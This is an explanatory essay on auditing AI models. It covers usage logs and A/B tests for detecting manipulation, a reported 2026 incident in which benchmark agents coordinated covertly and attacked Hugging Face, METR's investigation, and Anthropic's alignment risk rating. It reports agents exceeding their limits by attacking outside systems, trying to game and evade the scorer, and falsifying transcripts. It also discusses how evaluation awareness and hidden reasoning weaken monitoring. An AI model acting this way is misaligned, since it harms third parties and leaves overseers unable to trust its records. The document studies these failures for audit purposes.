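A company's usage logs show how a model behaves with real users over months, which no laboratory study does. An auditor could use them to count how often the model promotes a sponsor, check whether it does so more with certain people, and follow one person's conversations in order. Logs are good evidence of what the model tends to do and what users are exposed to. They are much weaker evidence of how the model affects users, because people who talk to a companion app for hours may have been lonelier to begin with. Logs also don't record what users believe or what they would have done offline.

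Randomised deployment, as in an A/B test, solves the first of these problems. OpenAI's A/B test of its GPT-4o update recorded whether users liked the answers, but a company could also ask a random sample of users of each version about their beliefs several weeks later. It wouldn't need to ask beforehand, since the groups would start out alike on average. With the earlier version as the reference model, comparing the groups would show whether the update had changed what users believe.

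An average over all users can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose the new version tries to influence people in 1% of conversations and moves their beliefs by 10 points when it does. If each person has one conversation, the average effect is 0.1 points. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would need about 628,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If it could survey only the people in the affected 1%, it would need 63 in each group.

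To find those people, the company should choose them by something the model couldn't have changed, such as the user's opening message. It could, for example, survey everyone whose first message asked which mixer to buy, whichever version answered. Selecting conversations in which the new version sounded manipulative would break the comparison, because there would be no matching group of people who used the old version.

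A test that gives users different versions of a model exposes them to possible harm without the consent that a laboratory study would require. But a company that releases an update to everyone exposes more people, and without a comparison group it learns much less about the effect. The company could reduce the risk by testing for obvious problems first, starting with a small group, and deciding in advance which results would end the trial. Outside auditors can't run this experiment, because only the company can decide which version each user gets.

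## Auditing frontier models in 2026: motives after an incident, assessments before release

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and investigators had to infer the agents' goals. Because nobody had planted a goal for auditors to find, the investigators had no correct answer to check against.

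### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, ExploitGym. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research group, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

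In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of starting to communicate, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, and they wanted to know how it worked so they could get round this check.

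No such check existed, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they didn't care about their scores, since the attack couldn't raise them. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of telling aims from mistakes. Here the investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, which suggested that the agents falsely believed the check existed.

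METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. It estimates that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, for most of the analysis.

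These analysis agents looked at 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers, and listed every motive that each one expressed:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
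| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents wanted both information about the scorer and solutions or records, so these counts can't show which mattered more. An analysis agent also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. If 15 of the agents in the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the two motives would be equally common. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. An agent could want records of earlier attempts to copy a solution or to see what the scorer had accepted.

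The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than the fact that the agents already had the flags. One important coordinator's behaviour also fits METR's explanation. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the benchmark's programs, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so its run may simply have ended.

### Their own scores or the group's

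The agents wanted to understand the scorer as a means to some other goal, and METR's records contain some evidence of what that goal was. Many agents shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but give the other agents useful information.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence that the agents cared about the group than they appear, because many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent prepared a risky experiment but removed it minutes before submitting, having decided that the discovery wasn't worth the danger to its own task. The agents seem to have given some weight to both the group and themselves, since an agent that cared only about the group might have gone ahead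 with the experiment, and one that cared only about itself would have had little reason to prepare it.

A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation. The system may just try very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information can be useful for that. This explains much of what happened, but it explains less well why some agents helped others to their own disadvantage. The agents rarely traded favours explicitly, so they weren't usually helping in return for something. They may also have been following a habit from training. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, but the terms of the investigation didn't allow METR to pursue this.

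Researchers could separate some of these explanations by telling the same model that the scorer never reads transcripts. An agent interested only in passing should then submit its flag and stop. If it kept attacking other systems, it would need another motive. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which METR couldn't test this way because OpenAI had deactivated and restricted it after the incident. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available but might behave differently.

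Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts also meant that a model involved in the attack was helping to judge the attackers' motives. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but doubts it would have caught them.

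The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of them. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden cases.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It runs to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

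METR's report was mostly limited to the week of the attack and tried to explain the agents' goals during it, while OpenAI also looked at where the behaviour came from. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment in May, more than two months before the attack, and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

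This description is compatible with METR's explanation. The task was to exploit a program in a particular way, while the agents were trying to get a passing score in any way they thought would work. A plausible cause is training that rewarded passing scores even when models had cheated to get them. But METR couldn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Its evidence therefore concerns what the agents wanted in one unusual situation. To call this an implicit goal, an auditor would have to show that it also explains the models' behaviour in other situations.

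METR has argued for investigations that go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How Anthropic reached a rating of "low"

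A developer assessing a model before release usually has no incident to explain, so it has to judge whether the model has a dangerous goal that hasn't yet shown in its behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers readers to a risk report from the previous month for the reasoning.

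Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests the rating on several claims. Some are about what would happen if a model did have bad goals. For example, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it would probably be able to mitigate much of the harm. Another claim is closer to an audit of implicit goals: the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company gives four arguments for this:

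- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training processes behind the current models were somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- Its alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Only the last argument relies directly on tests of the models in question. Together, the four can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each argument would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their starting value. If the arguments were independent, the four together would cut the odds to 1/81 of that value. But if earlier models seemed safe only because similar tests had missed the same problem, the first and last arguments would count as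 one, and the odds would fall only to 1/27.

Anthropic had been more confident in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave an earlier model, Fable 5, a rating of "very low". Later that month, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change from "very low" to "low" to uncertainty following those disclosures.

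### What the behavioural audit can show

The main new evidence about Opus 5.5's behaviour came from an automated audit that, like Petri, puts a model through simulated situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. The model was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it had been given. The audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

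Anthropic had also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The impossible tasks are a sensible addition after the Hugging Face attack, because agents that can't succeed honestly have more reason to cheat. The company acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

One limit is the number of scenarios. If a model behaved well in all 2,000, and they were a random sample of the situations it would meet in use, its true rate of bad behaviour could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 cases per million uses. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because they are designed to provoke particular problems, so the audit could easily overstate common failures and miss ones that nobody thought to test.

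Comparisons with earlier models have a different weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rely on comparisons that its own findings call into question, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. The July assessment of Opus 5 also relied on a comparison, finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Comparing a model with a reference model can reveal a change but not a fault that both share.

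The results in the Opus 5.5 card are mixed and only partly relevant to an audit of psychological influence. Opus 5.5 performed comparably to Opus 5 on user wellbeing, including mental health. It was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts but did worse in longer conversations about influence operations. Anthropic also tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

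The influence campaign test measures capability, and the conversations about influence operations involve people who want to misuse the model against others. Neither measures whether the model flatters or manipulates the person it is talking to without being asked. The wellbeing results come closer to measuring this, but a model can respond well to someone in distress and still be sycophantic in everyday conversations.

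### When the model knows it is a test

Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would make an audit look more reassuring than it should. Suppose the model recognised 90% of the 2,000 scenarios and always behaved well in those. Only the other 200 would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of bad behaviour as high as 1.5%, ten times the earlier figure.

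Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being evaluated, so they wanted to fool whatever would grade them. When they discussed falsifying their transcripts, the reasoning METR saw was always about the automated scorer, not people.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. An auditor can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude would have done the same if its instructions had described the systems as real.

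One way to reduce this problem is to search records of what models have already done. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

This is useful evidence, but four known incidents are too few to estimate how often the search misses one. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The records included many tests and training runs, so the model may have suspected it was being evaluated in some of them too.

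### How far to trust written reasoning

METR's account of the Hugging Face agents depends heavily on what the agents wrote before acting. They discussed cheating openly, even while trying to falsify the record of their actions. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought.

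That openness makes the transcripts more believable, but it may not last. If a developer penalised bad intentions in the reasoning during training, the model could learn not to write them down. Reasoning with no visible bad intentions would then be weak evidence of good ones, much as passing the filter was in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Reasoning can also be hard to follow even when an agent isn't trying to hide it. The agents wrote in fragments and used terms they had invented, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen the flag too early. METR marks parts of its paraphrases as guesses, and it left out one passage because it was too unsure of the meaning. This difficulty matters most for negative findings. METR's scans found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, which is much more reassuring if the agents usually wrote such plans down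 in a form the scans could recognise.

In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to increase its monitoring of chains of thought and strengthen its evaluations and alignment auditing. Anthropic monitors how its models are used inside the company and has measures that can block some actions.

Actions and messages provide evidence even when the reasoning is unclear. METR traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, which helped it reconstruct which agents had proposed a plan and which had carried it out. Auditors with the weights could also read the model's activations, which don't depend on what it writes, but METR couldn't even send prompts to the main model in the attack.

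### What outsiders could check

OpenAI gave METR more access than an outside auditor usually gets, including unedited reasoning and conversations with nine of its researchers. It also invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. A much simpler search later produced a set of 1,196 transcripts, which allowed METR to revise its report substantially.

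Readers of the published report see much less of the evidence than METR did. OpenAI allowed METR to quote the raw reasoning in only 30 places, while METR's private report had more than 100 such quotations. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An outsider can check whether METR's argument makes sense, but can't repeat the classification of the 100 agents.

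A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents if companies don't agree to it.

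METR had less access when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. It had 10 business days of API access, which it used to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The summary explicitly excludes any assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's launch post lists METR among the external evaluators, but METR's work is not independent support for the "low" rating.

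Sharing records with outsiders can help even before the outsiders read them. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company. How much they can verify will depend on their access. To check a rating like the one for Opus 5.5, they would need to see the model's unedited reasoning, as METR did at OpenAI. They would also need to run experiments on the model itself and see records of its training, neither of which METR was able to do.
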